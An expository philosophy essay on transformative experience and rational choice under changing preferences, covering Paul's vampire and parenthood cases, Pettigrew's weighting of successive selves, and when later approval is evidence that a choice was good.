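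Harman also distinguishes not knowing how parenthood will go from not knowing what it would be like if it went a certain way. A prospective parent can't know whether she will have a difficult pregnancy or a baby who sleeps badly, but this is ordinary uncertainty, which decision theory is designed to handle. Paul needs the stronger claim that a childless person cannot know what any of the possible outcomes would be like. Harman thinks this is false even of postpartum depression, since some women have been depressed before and others have seen a friend go through it.

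Krishnamurthy makes a similar point by moving Mary from the black-and-white room to a pink one, where she could form a fair idea of red. Most people who are considering parenthood have cared for, played with and been angry at other people, often including children, so their position is like Mary's in the pink room. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational decision, and that people can base them on effects of parenthood that are not themselves experiences. For example, parents usually have less money and sleep, and many childless people, such as graduate students, know what it is like to be poor and tired.

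Paul's article argues that experience with other people's children is not comparable to having one's own. Changing a nephew's nappy, she says, does not produce the biological responses that come with having one's own child. According to one reply in *Transformative experiences* (2015), an online discussion with Paul and the psychologist Paul Bloom, the transformation lies in the attachment between parent and child, which itself changes preferences and depends partly on which child one has. Krishnamurthy warns against relying too heavily on uniqueness, because every bowl of chocolate ice cream is also unique in some respect, yet people can still predict whether they will enjoy the next one.

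Paul replied in 2015 that Harman may well have known what parenthood was like before she had a child. If so, she had already gone through the epistemic transformation that parenthood would otherwise have brought. This reply saves the third premise, but it limits the argument to people whose earlier lives have not prepared them for parenthood. How many prospective parents that covers is an empirical question, and Harman suspects that her case is fairly common. But she could confirm her expectations only after her child was born, and other people may have felt just as sure and been wrong.

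Other philosophers attribute the difficulty to limits of imagination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kind (2020) argues that imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining an evening of babysitting, so someone with a good enough imagination could work up from babysitting to parenthood. Arpaly (2020) thinks that most people have poor imaginations. They leave out details, as when someone pictures a giraffe drinking coffee and doesn't realise that the coffee would be cold before it reached the stomach. They are also overconfident, so they dismiss reports that could correct them. For example, a family might refuse to believe a depressed relative's account of depression.

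Paul's argument does not depend on a special kind of knowledge that only experience can provide, so it can survive if Kind and Arpaly are right and there is no such knowledge. Paul says that a prospective parent could learn the value of having a child if a perfect physical duplicate of her had one first and told her which values to assign, but that this possibility is irrelevant to real decisions. A chooser with a poor imagination still lacks the value she needs. Kind's account offers more hope than Paul's, because people can practise imagining. Kind's account is least plausible for someone deaf or blind from birth who is considering an operation to gain the missing sense, since she may have no similar experience to start from.

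Part of this disagreement may come from the word "know". *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* argues that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, so some versions of Paul's argument may use the word in two senses. A childless person cannot fully know what parenthood is like, so the third premise is true, but she may need only partial knowledge to estimate its value. If so, the fourth premise is true only of people who have almost no idea what to expect, and the two premises together do not support Paul's conclusion.

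The psychological research on this point is still limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Zimmerman and Ullman (2020), who modelled how people deal with uncertainty about unfamiliar things and concluded that they can make informed decisions about trying them. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who has eaten only red and green grapes and is offered a yellow one. She can expect it to taste roughly like other grapes, and if she had never eaten a grape, she could rely on what she knew of other fruit. This counts against the third premise wherever a new experience closely resembles familiar ones. Harman and Paul disagree about whether parenthood does.

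Villiger reports a more direct test, a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) of studies in which people predicted how they would feel about future events. The predictions were no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones, though they may have been poor for both. But if Paul is right that people are in a much worse position when they face a transformative experience, one would expect their predictions about transformative outcomes to be less accurate than those about familiar ones.

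*When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, 2024), which Paul co-wrote, proposes a computational framework for defining epistemically transformative experiences. The framework bears on the third premise because a formal definition would give Paul and her critics a common standard for when earlier experience is enough. They would still need evidence about actual parents to say who meets that standard.

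### Learning the value from other people

The critics' simplest counterexample targets the fourth premise, which says that a chooser who cannot know what an experience is like cannot work out its value. Harman imagines a mysterious box. Everyone who has opened it reports an amazing experience unlike anything they expected, and they all seem to be living more fulfilling lives. Someone who has never looked inside can rationally decide to open it. She could just as rationally decide not to open a second box that had made everyone who opened it miserable. Dougherty and colleagues describe a similar case, the Mystery Closet, a free funfair attraction that thousands of customers have entered and all have greatly valued.

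Most people know that torture and a year in solitary confinement are terrible without having experienced either. Dougherty and colleagues add that observation can also reveal an experience's value. Someone watching a happy dog on a beach can tell that its experience is good without knowing what it is like to be a dog. When people's reports of an experience differ, a chooser can set her probabilities to match. If half of those who try durian, a strong-smelling Asian fruit, quite like it and half feel slightly sick, Mary can give each result a probability of 0.5.

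Paul told Dougherty and colleagues that it can be rational to accept such reports in these simple cases. She thinks parenthood is harder because people vary so widely in how they value it. Dougherty and colleagues agree that it is harder but deny that this has anything to do with new kinds of experience. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. Nobody knows how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste, even though everyone knows what toothpaste is like. They think prospective parents face the same problem because their evidence is sparse and messy.

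This explanation seems right for many cases, and it suggests that better data would help. Paul found little support for parenthood in the surveys. In one analysis, no group of parents reported higher emotional well-being than people without children, not even parents whose children had grown up and left home. Other results were mixed. In one study, fathers were more satisfied with their lives than childless men, but mothers were no more satisfied than childless women. A person also can't learn from averages like these whether she would be one of the fortunate parents or one of the unfortunate ones. Paul suspects that more research will be of limited help, because a person can't place herself in the right group without a kind of self-knowledge that she can't have before the experience.

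The philosopher Sarah Moss has made this doubt more precise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. Suppose that half the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. If a fifth decline one, the figure among the rest must be 60 per cent (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5), so the overall figure of 50 per cent is wrong for both groups. A pregnant woman who has not decided about the epidural cannot rule out that she will be among those who decline one, so by Moss's standard she does not know that her chance of finding childbirth miraculous is 50 per cent.

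Researchers at least know which question to ask about epidurals, but nobody knows which traits decide whether a person will take to parenthood, so a prospective parent could belong to an exceptional group without realising it. Moss's point supports Paul even if Kind is right about imagination, because it concerns the use of statistics rather than knowledge of what an experience is like. But this support is limited, because people often have to act on probabilities that fall short of knowledge, and a careful estimate can be a rational basis for a decision even if it turns out to be wrong.

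### Whether borrowed values are authentic

Paul's remaining defence is that a choice based on other people's reports would not really be the chooser's own. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that having a child would make her happy but decides against it purely because the figures show that childless people do better. Paul finds this bizarre, because Sally's own feelings about having a child played no part in the decision. A prospective parent must therefore either ignore her own sense of what she wants in order to decide rationally, or follow it and not decide rationally.

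Dougherty and colleagues do not find Sally bizarre. She wanted to be happy, learned that she had probably been wrong about what would make her happy, and changed her mind. They suggest that Paul conflates two ways a decision can be first-personal. A person can reach it by imagining the outcome from the inside, or can aim to satisfy their own preferences. Authenticity plausibly requires the second, which they can do with evidence from any source.

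Paul's own exceptions make her position harder to defend. According to Villiger, she accepts that a person can rationally and authentically refuse heroin without imagining its effects, because science predicts them so reliably. An authentic chooser also doesn't have to imagine being attacked by sharks before deciding against it. If an authentic choice can be based on very reliable evidence from other people, then less reliable evidence would seem to make the choice riskier but no less the chooser's own. Villiger also notes that nobody has yet given a satisfactory definition of authentic choice. Paul's worry may be strongest for people like Sally, who are setting aside a definite view of their own for an average. Many others have no clear expectation of parenthood, and they lose less by asking their friends.

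The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one it is known for. Some people cannot decide rationally about parenthood by imagining it, because they have too little relevant experience, but they may still be able to decide rationally in other ways. Paul herself proposes choosing in order to discover what the new life is like.

### Unknown values and changed values

Even if a prospective vampire could learn exactly how good a vampire's life would be for her, she would still have a problem, because the bite would change the preferences she uses to judge it. The difficulties of unknown value and changed values can each occur alone. Someone about to taste Vegemite for the first time does not know whether she will like it, but tasting it will not change what she cares about. The man who feared becoming a boring parent could predict his future values quite well, but he disliked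 them.

Dougherty and colleagues think that new kinds of experience pose no special problem for decision theory, but they accept that changes of preference do. If the preferences a person will have later matter in their own right to what she should do now, the standard theory is either incomplete or in need of an extension. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed an extension that combines the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves.

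Testimony does much less to solve this second problem. The Mystery Closet doesn't change what its visitors care about, so their praise is evidence that Mary would enjoy it by her present standards. Becoming a vampire, in Paul's example, does change what a person cares about. Her 2014 book describes a neighbour who was a vegetarian and a practising Buddhist until a vampire bit her against her will, and who now says she loves her new life. The neighbour's report may be entirely accurate about how good the life is for someone with a vampire's preferences.

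Even with complete information, a chooser who now prefers human life would be like the walker whose two sets of utilities supported opposite choices about the umbrella. If she refuses the bite, she knows that she would have been glad to be a vampire, and learning more about vampires could not settle whether that should affect her choice.

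## Whose preferences should count when preferences change

Suppose the prospective vampire learns everything she could want to know before the bite, including what a vampire's life is like, how good it would be by her present values, and how good by the values she would have afterwards. She rates the two lives as follows, and we assume for now that all four numbers are on the same scale.

| | Staying human | Being a vampire |
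|---|---|---|
| By her human values | 10 | 2 |
| By her vampire values | 1 | 9 |

Someone offered the chance to become a vampire will be glad of her choice either way, because she keeps her human values if she refuses and acquires a vampire's values if she accepts. Such a choice is self-ratifying, meaning that whichever option she takes leaves her with values that approve of it. She therefore can't decide by asking which option she would approve of afterwards. She still has to settle whether to go by how she rates the options now, how she would rate them later, or some mixture of the two.

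### Going by present preferences

The simplest rule is to choose by the preferences one has when deciding. Under this rule, someone who now rates human life 10 and a vampire's life 2 should refuse to become a vampire. Chang suggested this rule as a default, and it is most appealing when someone holds ideals she would be ashamed to lose.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist."

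In middle age the Russian changes his mind and tells his wife that he releases her from the promise. Parfit thinks she might well feel that he can't. He contrasts her with someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes. That person can ignore the friend's begging because addiction clouds the friend's judgment, but nothing has clouded the Russian's. Normally a person of sound mind can release others from promises they made to him. The wife can therefore feel bound only if she thinks she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, and that her husband is merely his "later self".

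Parfit's theory of personal identity makes this way of thinking more plausible. On what he calls the Complex View, a person's survival consists in bodily and psychological continuity, and the psychological part depends on connections such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits. These connections can be stronger or weaker, like the ties between England before and after the Norman Conquest. Where they are weak, he thinks it can be more accurate to describe a life as a series of selves.

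Parfit was writing about promises, but his example also makes the young man's precautions look reasonable. But we may sympathize with him partly because we approve of his ideals. Suppose a young landowner despises the peasants, fears that age will make him charitable, and has his wife promise to stop him giving anything away. Choosing by present preferences would justify his precautions just as well, yet they are much less attractive. Parfit's example shows that someone can sensibly protect his values against his own later change of mind, but not whether he may do so because the values are his now or because they are good ones.

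In other cases the rule seems absurd. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so it would be silly to buy it because of his present tastes. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, once made the same mistake as a joke. When Pettigrew said he might learn to like it, his brother objected that he would then end up eating it.

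A defender of the rule can reply that Erik's deeper preferences never change. He wants to enjoy himself at every age, and only the things he enjoys will be different. If he chooses by that present preference, he will turn the trip down. Pettigrew accepts this reply for tastes but doubts it works for values. One of his main examples is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and taking a job in conservation. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and police work would probably make her value conformity much more. It is hard to name a lasting preference of hers, like Erik's for enjoyment, other than a preference for getting whatever she endorses at the time.

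Someone who always judged by her present values would also have no reason to give independent weight to the values she might grow into. Pettigrew worries that this leads to a kind of parochialism. Judging this way, the man who feared becoming a boring parent would have to stay childless if he found a parent's life distasteful enough, no matter how happy he knew parenthood would make him.

### Going by the preferences one will have

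An alternative is to choose by the preferences one will have when living with the result. In a self-ratifying choice, those preferences depend on which option one takes. If the rule only requires the prospective vampire to pick an option she will prefer once she has taken it, both options qualify. To decide between them, she has to compare how highly she would rate each life while living it. She would rate human life 10 as a human and a vampire's life 9 as a vampire, so she should refuse.

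Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, defends a theory of this kind, arguing that a person's feelings about a life count when she is leading it, and that how she would have felt about it had she never led it is irrelevant. When we compare the two lives, we therefore ignore the human's low opinion of vampires and the vampire's low opinion of humans. This seems fair to the boring parent, since he wasn't living family life when he disliked it.

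The philosopher R.A. Briggs offered a related proposal in 2015. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Briggs gives priority to a person's actual preferences over her counterfactual ones, but doesn't give her present preferences priority over her future ones. If she refused the bite, she would never have the vampire's preferences, so the fact that she would have loved being a vampire would be no objection to her staying human. If she accepted, she would actually have both sets of preferences, one after the other. She would have lost 8 units by her human values and gained 8 by her vampire values. On this way of applying the idea, refusing satisfies all the preferences she ever has, while accepting satisfies only the later ones.

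Pettigrew objects that judging each life by the values of the person living it makes it too easy to give up what one values now. On this view, if the vampire's rating were 11 instead of 9, the woman would have to accept the bite, however much it repelled her. Someone who would give up any of her values for a life that fit her new values slightly better hardly seems to hold them. The objection is stronger for changes in values than for changes in taste. Few people would mind taking a pill that made them like broccoli, but many would refuse one that made them stop caring about their friends, even if it came with new company they would enjoy.

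Another of his objections is to a version of the rule that judges each moment by whether the person gets what she wants at that moment. Chinara, a writer, badly wants to have finished a novel but doesn't much care for writing one. She expects to lose interest in having finished it as soon as she has. At no moment will she have what she wants at that moment, yet it isn't irrational for her to start writing. The example counts less clearly against Bykvist, since Chinara might think well of her life as a whole while she works.

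Even for a single stage of life, it can be unclear whose attitude matters. Moreno discusses Thomas Nagel's example of someone who prefers adventure to quiet when young and changes his mind in old age. One could judge how well his youth went by what he thought of it then or by what he thinks of it now. Moreno argues that well-being at a particular time is not a single concept, and that philosophers should split it into separate questions. If that is right, Bykvist's theory answers one of these questions and needs a further argument that a chooser should ask that one.

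Voorhoeve sees serious problems with judging a change by either the person's current preferences or her later ones. Using her current preferences ignores how she would see her own interests afterwards, while using her later ones may measure her welfare by values that are alien to her now. He suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods and conditions that people with many different ideas of a good life recognise as valuable. Such a list would help most when both options affect the same widely shared goods. It would help less in the vampire's case if human and vampire both valued companionship and excitement but disagreed about how much of one to trade for the other.

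### Weighing all of one's selves

Some philosophers think that a prudent person should give weight to the preferences she has at each time in her life. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes a most prudent life as one in which a person consistently fits together his past, present and future desires and fulfills them as well as he can. Pettigrew turns this idea into a calculation. He treats a person as something like a university, which lasts for generations while its members change. The present self is the chief executive and makes decisions on behalf of the person's selves at all times.

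The calculation has four steps:

1. List the ways things might turn out, and include in each a description of what the person would value at each time.
2. For each self, give a utility to every outcome, using one scale for all of them.
3. Give each self a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted average of the selves' utilities for each outcome.
4. Multiply these averages by the probabilities of the outcomes, add them up for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

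For an outcome s, the average is

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

where U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the selves who exist in that outcome, and α₁ to αₙ are their weights. The expected utility of an option A is then the sum of P(s given A) × U(s), as in the standard theory.

Pettigrew takes all the probabilities from the present self. Every self wants accurate beliefs, he argues, so none can complain if the present self uses the best evidence available. But the selves don't all want the same things, and a future self could complain if the present self ignored her values.

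In Aneri's case, Pettigrew supposes that she now gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, she will come to give police work 10. If she goes into conservation, her values will stay the same. He leaves her past selves out and writes α for the weight of her present self, which gives:

- Police: 3α + 10(1 − α)
- Conservation: 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5

Aneri should join the police if α is less than 5/7 and choose conservation if it is greater. Counting only her present self would make α 1, so she should choose conservation, while counting only her later self would make it 0, so she should join the police. The present-preference and future-preference rules are therefore the extremes of Pettigrew's method, at least in a case this simple.

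If the prospective vampire gives equal weight to her self before the decision and her self after it, staying human scores (10 + 10)/2 = 10 and becoming a vampire scores (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5, so she should refuse. The vampire's rating of 1 for human life isn't in either score, because she never becomes a vampire if she stays human.

### Uncertain future preferences and the choice of weights

Nobody has such complete information in practice, and Pettigrew treats uncertainty about future values like uncertainty about the weather. Suppose someone is considering adopting a child and doesn't know how much she would value being a parent. From what other parents say, she estimates a 10 per cent chance that it would be worth 10 to her, a 60 per cent chance that it would be worth 3, and a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth −12. The expected value for her later self is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12)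 = −0.8. She now rates parenthood 1, and she rates a childless life 0 both now and later. If her present and later values get equal weight, adopting scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.1, slightly more than the 0 for remaining childless.

The weights are harder to estimate, since she couldn't learn them from other parents. Pettigrew follows Parfit in linking them to how closely two selves are connected. He suggests giving more weight to a self whose sacrifices benefit the present self, who shares her memories, beliefs and ways of thinking, or who has similar values. A vampire might share few of the woman's values, so on this view its ratings should count for less. This partly answers the worry that people could justify any change of values by how satisfied they would be afterwards, but it also favours the values she already has.

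The preferences of past selves can count as well. Pettigrew imagines Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician and gave up time with her friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. On the same day, some friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what you wanted ten years earlier. Pettigrew replies that Blandine owes her university place to the work of her earlier selves, so she may reasonably give some weight to what they were working for. He compares her to a young woman who considers her late grandmother's hopes because the grandmother made sacrifices for her education.

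One difference is that the grandmother never stopped wanting her granddaughter to go to university, whereas Blandine gave up music of her own accord. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's earlier selves also kept its ambition for as long as it existed. This is convincing only if we take talk of separate selves literally. On a more ordinary view, Blandine is one person who changed her mind, and she need not give any weight to an ambition she no longer has.

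A defender of the present-preference rule might say that none of this is necessary. If the woman cares about the vampire she might become, her present utilities already reflect that concern, and she can maximise them. Pettigrew replies by distinguishing two kinds of utility. Aneri's "local" utilities represent how much she values conformity and independence at a given time, and her "global" utilities are the ones she should use to decide. He asks how the global utilities should depend on the local ones. The distinction is useful because someone can dislike a way of life and still think that her future liking for it ought to count. But it doesn't show that she must give her future self any weight. A person who cared only about her present values could accept the distinction and set α at 1.

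The method also has a technical difficulty, which Pettigrew illustrates with two friends, Maura and Noni, deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Each rates staying at home 0. Maura would rate a film about the president 3 and a political drama set in the city −5, while Noni's ratings are the reverse. Each is 75 per cent confident that the film is the kind she likes, so going has an expected utility of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 for each of them. If they average their expected utilities, going gets 1, so they should go. But if they first average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds get −1, so they should stay at home.

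The same thing can happen with one person's successive selves, so the method may give different answers depending on how finely she describes the outcomes. Pettigrew solves this by describing them in enough detail that no further fact would change any self's rating. This gives a definite answer in principle, but it requires the chooser to foresee everything that any of her possible future selves might care about.

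### Putting two sets of values on one scale

The scores for staying human and becoming a vampire also depend on the assumption that all four ratings are on the same scale. Utilities have no natural unit, so a vampire who rates human life 1 and her own life 9 could equally well call them 2 and 18, or 3 and 27. Her preferences would be the same, but the result of the calculation would not:

| Vampire's ratings of human life and vampire life | Staying human | Becoming a vampire |
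|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | (10 + 10)/2 = 10 | (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5 |
| 2 and 18 | (10 + 10)/2 = 10 | (2 + 18)/2 = 10 |
| 3 and 27 | (10 + 10)/2 = 10 | (2 + 27)/2 = 14.5 |

She should refuse if we use the original numbers, the options tie if we double them, and she should accept if we triple them. Bykvist's comparison is just as sensitive to this scaling, since 10 is greater than 9 but less than 18. Only the present-preference rule avoids the problem, because it uses a single set of ratings.

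The result also depends on the zero point of the ratings. Adding 9 to each of the vampire's original ratings gives 10 and 18, and the options tie again. The vampire exists only if the woman accepts the bite, so adding a constant to the vampire's ratings changes the score of that option alone. If the same selves existed whatever the woman chose, the constant would change every option's score equally and leave their ranking the same.

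Pettigrew considers several ways of fixing a common scale. The zero-one rule assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. He imagines a man who keeps thinking up worse tortures. Each new torture becomes the 0 on his scale and raises the utility of everything above it, so he seems to value lemon ice cream more just because he has imagined a worse torture. The rule also has an odd effect on self-ratifying choices. If the only outcomes are human life and vampire life, staying human scores 1 from both selves, while becoming a vampire scores 0 from the present self and 1 from the later one. Staying human would win whenever the present self had any weight, however much the vampire loved her life.

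The economist John Harsanyi proposed relying on empathy. The woman would ask whether she would rather be a human with one outcome or a vampire with another, and build a single scale from her answers. To answer accurately, she would have to see life as a vampire does, and Paul argues that people cannot empathize in this way across a transformative experience.

Another approach, which Pettigrew adapts from Jacob Ross's work on moral uncertainty, is to look for outcomes whose value hasn't changed. Aneri might say that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as much after joining the police as she did before. But a complete outcome includes her career as well as what she eats, and eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer is now worth more to her than it was. At most, the difference in value between the two flavours has stayed the same, which would fix the unit of her scale but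 not its zero point.

Pettigrew's own solution, the "matching intervals" method, compares changes in utility with differences that the person already recognises. The woman now values human life at 10 and a vampire's life at 2, a difference of 8 units. Suppose she could judge that becoming a vampire would lower the value she gives human life by the same amount, from 10 to 2, and raise the value she gives a vampire's life by twice as much, from 2 to 18. These two judgments fix both the unit and the zero of the vampire's scale, and with equal weights the options tie.

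The method requires her to compare how much she wants something at one time with how much she wants it at another, though she needn't say how intensely she wants it in absolute terms. The vampire seems better placed to make this comparison, since she can remember being human. But she has to decide while she is still human. She could ask other vampires how much their feelings changed, but their memories might be unreliable, because someone who now loves being a vampire may underestimate how much she used to love the sun.

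### Paul's objections

Paul reviewed Pettigrew's book in 2022, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her objection that his method treats a person's future selves as third parties, when the person should regard them as fully part of herself. Most people who save for old age expect to be the pensioner who benefits, and don't think of themselves as bargaining with someone whose interests compete with theirs. Pettigrew's method combines the wishes of successive selves much as a committee might combine its members' wishes, and this leaves out whatever makes a future one's own.

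He can reply that the weights depend on how closely the selves are connected, so he isn't treating a future self like a stranger. The young Russian also seems to have thought of his older self as someone else, and his plea to his wife is at least understandable. But if transformation turns the later self into something like another person, the woman may now be asking what she owes to somebody she could bring into existence, rather than what is best for her. Prudence alone might not answer that question.

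Paul also objects that Pettigrew assumes the utilities of different selves can be meaningfully compared. The encyclopedia mentions research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare, which suggests that such comparisons are difficult. It adds that philosophers widely agree these comparisons are necessary if future preferences are to matter at all. If no common scale exists, Bykvist's comparison of lives fails along with Pettigrew's theory, and only the present-preference rule still gives an answer in the vampire's case. This is a practical advantage, but it isn't evidence that present preferences deserve all the weight.

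A rough scale might be enough in some cases. Pettigrew suggests representing imprecise values by a set of utility functions and averaging each in turn. If the right numbers for the vampire could be anywhere from the original ones to three times as large, becoming a vampire scores between 5.5 and 14.5, while staying human scores 10, so the calculation doesn't show which option is better. But if she now rated a vampire's life at −20, becoming one would score at most (−20 + 27)/2 = 3.5, and she could refuse without knowing the exact scale.

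### When each option leaves one wishing for the other

With other choices, a person will wish they had chosen differently whatever they do. Bykvist considers someone who will wish to be unmarried if he marries and wish to be married if he doesn't. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), this is because marriage would give him perfectionist ideas about what a marriage should be. Pettigrew's example is Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had written it. Pettigrew calls such choices "self-frustrating", a term he takes from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, who call choices like the vampire's "self-reinforcing".

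If he insisted on an option that he would still prefer afterwards, he could not choose here. He can still choose by his present preferences, though he knows that he will regret the choice. Bykvist's and Pettigrew's methods also give an answer, because neither depends on which life he will wish for afterwards. Suppose that he would rate marriage 4 and single life 7 if he married, and single life 6 and marriage 9 if he stayed single. On Bykvist's view he should compare how he would rate each life while living it, 4 for marriage and 6 for single life, and stay single. If he now rates both lives 5, Pettigrew's method with equal weights gives marriage (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 and single life (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5, so he should again stay single.

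Pettigrew uses two imaginary menus to argue that it can be reasonable to choose a life while knowing that one will envy the alternative. The first menu starts with a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then he gets the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes him hate the sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less, and then he gets the ice cream. He will prefer the ice cream whichever menu he picks, but he should obviously pick the one with the sorbet, because he will love what he eats. He can wish he had the ice cream without thinking he chose the wrong menu.

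The diner can compare loving one dessert with hating another by how much pleasure each gives him. The unmarried man has no such common measure if marriage would change what he thinks a good life is. Doubling the married man's ratings, from 4 and 7 to 8 and 14, would leave his preferences unchanged, but marriage would then score (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5, more than single life.

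## What later approval shows

A person who has lived with a choice knows how it turned out. If she is glad of it, that seems to be a reason to think she chose well, however much weight her new preferences deserve in themselves. Someone still deciding can reason the same way by predicting which choice she will be glad of.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) first imagines deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. She then gives other arguments of the same form. A fourteen-year-old might reason that if she conceives a child now, she will love him and be glad she had him, so she should conceive now. The parents of a deaf baby might refuse a cochlear implant, which would enable him to hear, by similar reasoning. They expect that deafness will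 shape his character, and that they will love him as he is and be glad they refused, so they should refuse. Harman thinks the argument about the paper is good and the other two are bad, and she tries to explain the difference.

Sometimes being glad about a choice is a mistake. Harman mentions a drug that would lead someone to make terrible choices and feel happy about them, and an expedition on which misleading evidence would convince the explorer that she had made an important discovery. But a teenage mother who is glad she had her child need not be mistaken about anything. She may accept that if she had waited, her life would have gone better and she would have been a more responsible parent, and still prefer to have the child she has. Harman finds this preference entirely reasonable.

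The teenager's reasoning would work if a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires were true. According to this principle, a person should have a preference now if she reasonably expects that she will have it later, that it will be reasonable, and that she will be no worse then at knowing the facts or judging what is valuable. Some philosophers defend a similar principle about beliefs. If a chemist reasonably expects that tomorrow's test will convince her a sample is contaminated, she should arguably believe it today. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth about the sample won't change overnight. But what a person can reasonably prefer can change, because it depends partly on whom she loves. The fourteen-year-old doesn't yet love the child she might conceive, so she doesn't yet have the mother's reason for preferring that he exist.

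The teenager's choice is also self-ratifying, since if she waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that one. By her reasoning, then, she should both conceive now and wait. Harman agrees that this conflict reveals a mistake in the reasoning but doesn't think it fully explains the mistake. It would be unreasonable for the girl to conceive at fourteen, and the conflict alone doesn't show this, because someone could conclude from it that both options are reasonable when a person will be glad either way.

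Choosing the option one would be *more* glad of doesn't help either. Harman imagines a woman who is barely managing with four children and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family much worse off. If she had the child, she would find it unbearable to think of him not existing. If she didn't, she would be only mildly glad to have been sensible. The difference arises because love is a stronger feeling than prudence, and has no bearing on which choice is wiser.

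Harman concludes that being glad of a choice is usually a sign that one chose well, but that other facts can defeat it. In the movie case, an evening's work would make things better, which is why she should work and why she will be glad she did. The sign fails when the gladness has another source, such as love for a particular person or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Harman finds the same error in the reasoning of someone who likes her habit of challenging authority but expects the army reserves to make her tougher, more respectful and pleased with the change. The man who feared becoming a boring parent could have made the same mistake. If Harman is right, predictions of gladness are least reliable in transformative choices, where people have little else to guide them.

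### Affirming a decision that was wrong

R. Jay Wallace reaches a similar conclusion in *Précis of The View from Here* (2016). He defines "all-in regret" as a preference that some past event had gone otherwise, which commits a person to changing it if he could. Affirmation is the opposite preference. Wallace argues that a young mother who affirms her child's existence must also affirm her decision to conceive, because the child would not exist without it. He calls this spread of affirmation from the things we love to whatever made them possible the "affirmation dynamic". The mother's decision may still have been wrong, and her inability to regret it does not justify it after the fact.

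Wallace also discusses the painter in Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck", who is loosely based on Paul Gauguin and abandons his family to pursue his art. The painter can't know beforehand whether he will succeed, and Williams suggested that only success could justify what he did. If he becomes a great painter, he will be unable to wish he had stayed at home, because his work will give his life its meaning. Wallace denies that this retroactively justifies the decision.

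Williams's case is more persuasive if it rests on the paintings, since other people can judge those. The painter's attitude adds little, because a mediocre Gauguin who adored his own work would be just as unable to regret his choice.

The affirmation dynamic also has more disturbing consequences. Some people love activities that only great wealth makes possible, and Wallace thinks this commits them to affirming the unjust social conditions that produced the wealth, a problem he calls the "bourgeois predicament". Many people exist only because a war brought their grandparents together. Wallace concludes that, for all we know, our attachments commit us to affirming atrocities, and he describes this as a modest form of nihilism.

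Affirming something we love probably doesn't commit us to affirming everything it required. *Can We Intend the Past* explains that Wallace thinks love involves something like a willingness to bring about whatever its object required. But a woman who met her husband in a refugee camp can be glad to have him without being willing to start the war that drove them there. Even if Wallace is right about what she must affirm, her affirmation is not evidence in favour of the war.

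### When approval is evidence

Probability theory can make Harman's idea of a sign more precise. Later approval is evidence that a change was good if approval is more likely after a good change than after a bad one. It is strong evidence only if it would probably have been absent had the change been bad. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much difference it makes:

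odds that the change was good, given approval = odds beforehand × P(approval given good) / P(approval given bad)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose we think a change is as likely to be good as bad, so the odds beforehand are 1 to 1. If people later approve of 90 per cent of good changes of this kind and 10 per cent of bad ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Learning that someone approves of the change should then raise our odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9 that it was good. If people approve of 90 per cent of the bad changes too, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

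A survey in which almost everyone is glad of what they did may show very little, because we also need to know how people feel when the same sort of change goes badly. Harman would probably regret a wasted evening at her desk, so her satisfaction with a night's work is evidence that it went well. Most mothers love their children whether or not they had them at a sensible time, so their gladness is little evidence that the timing was good. Approval is equally common after good changes in both cases, so the difference lies in how people feel after bad ones. The prospective vampire's friends would praise their new lives even if becoming vampires had ruined them by any human standard, and the approval of AI successors trained to approve of a handover would be no better evidence.

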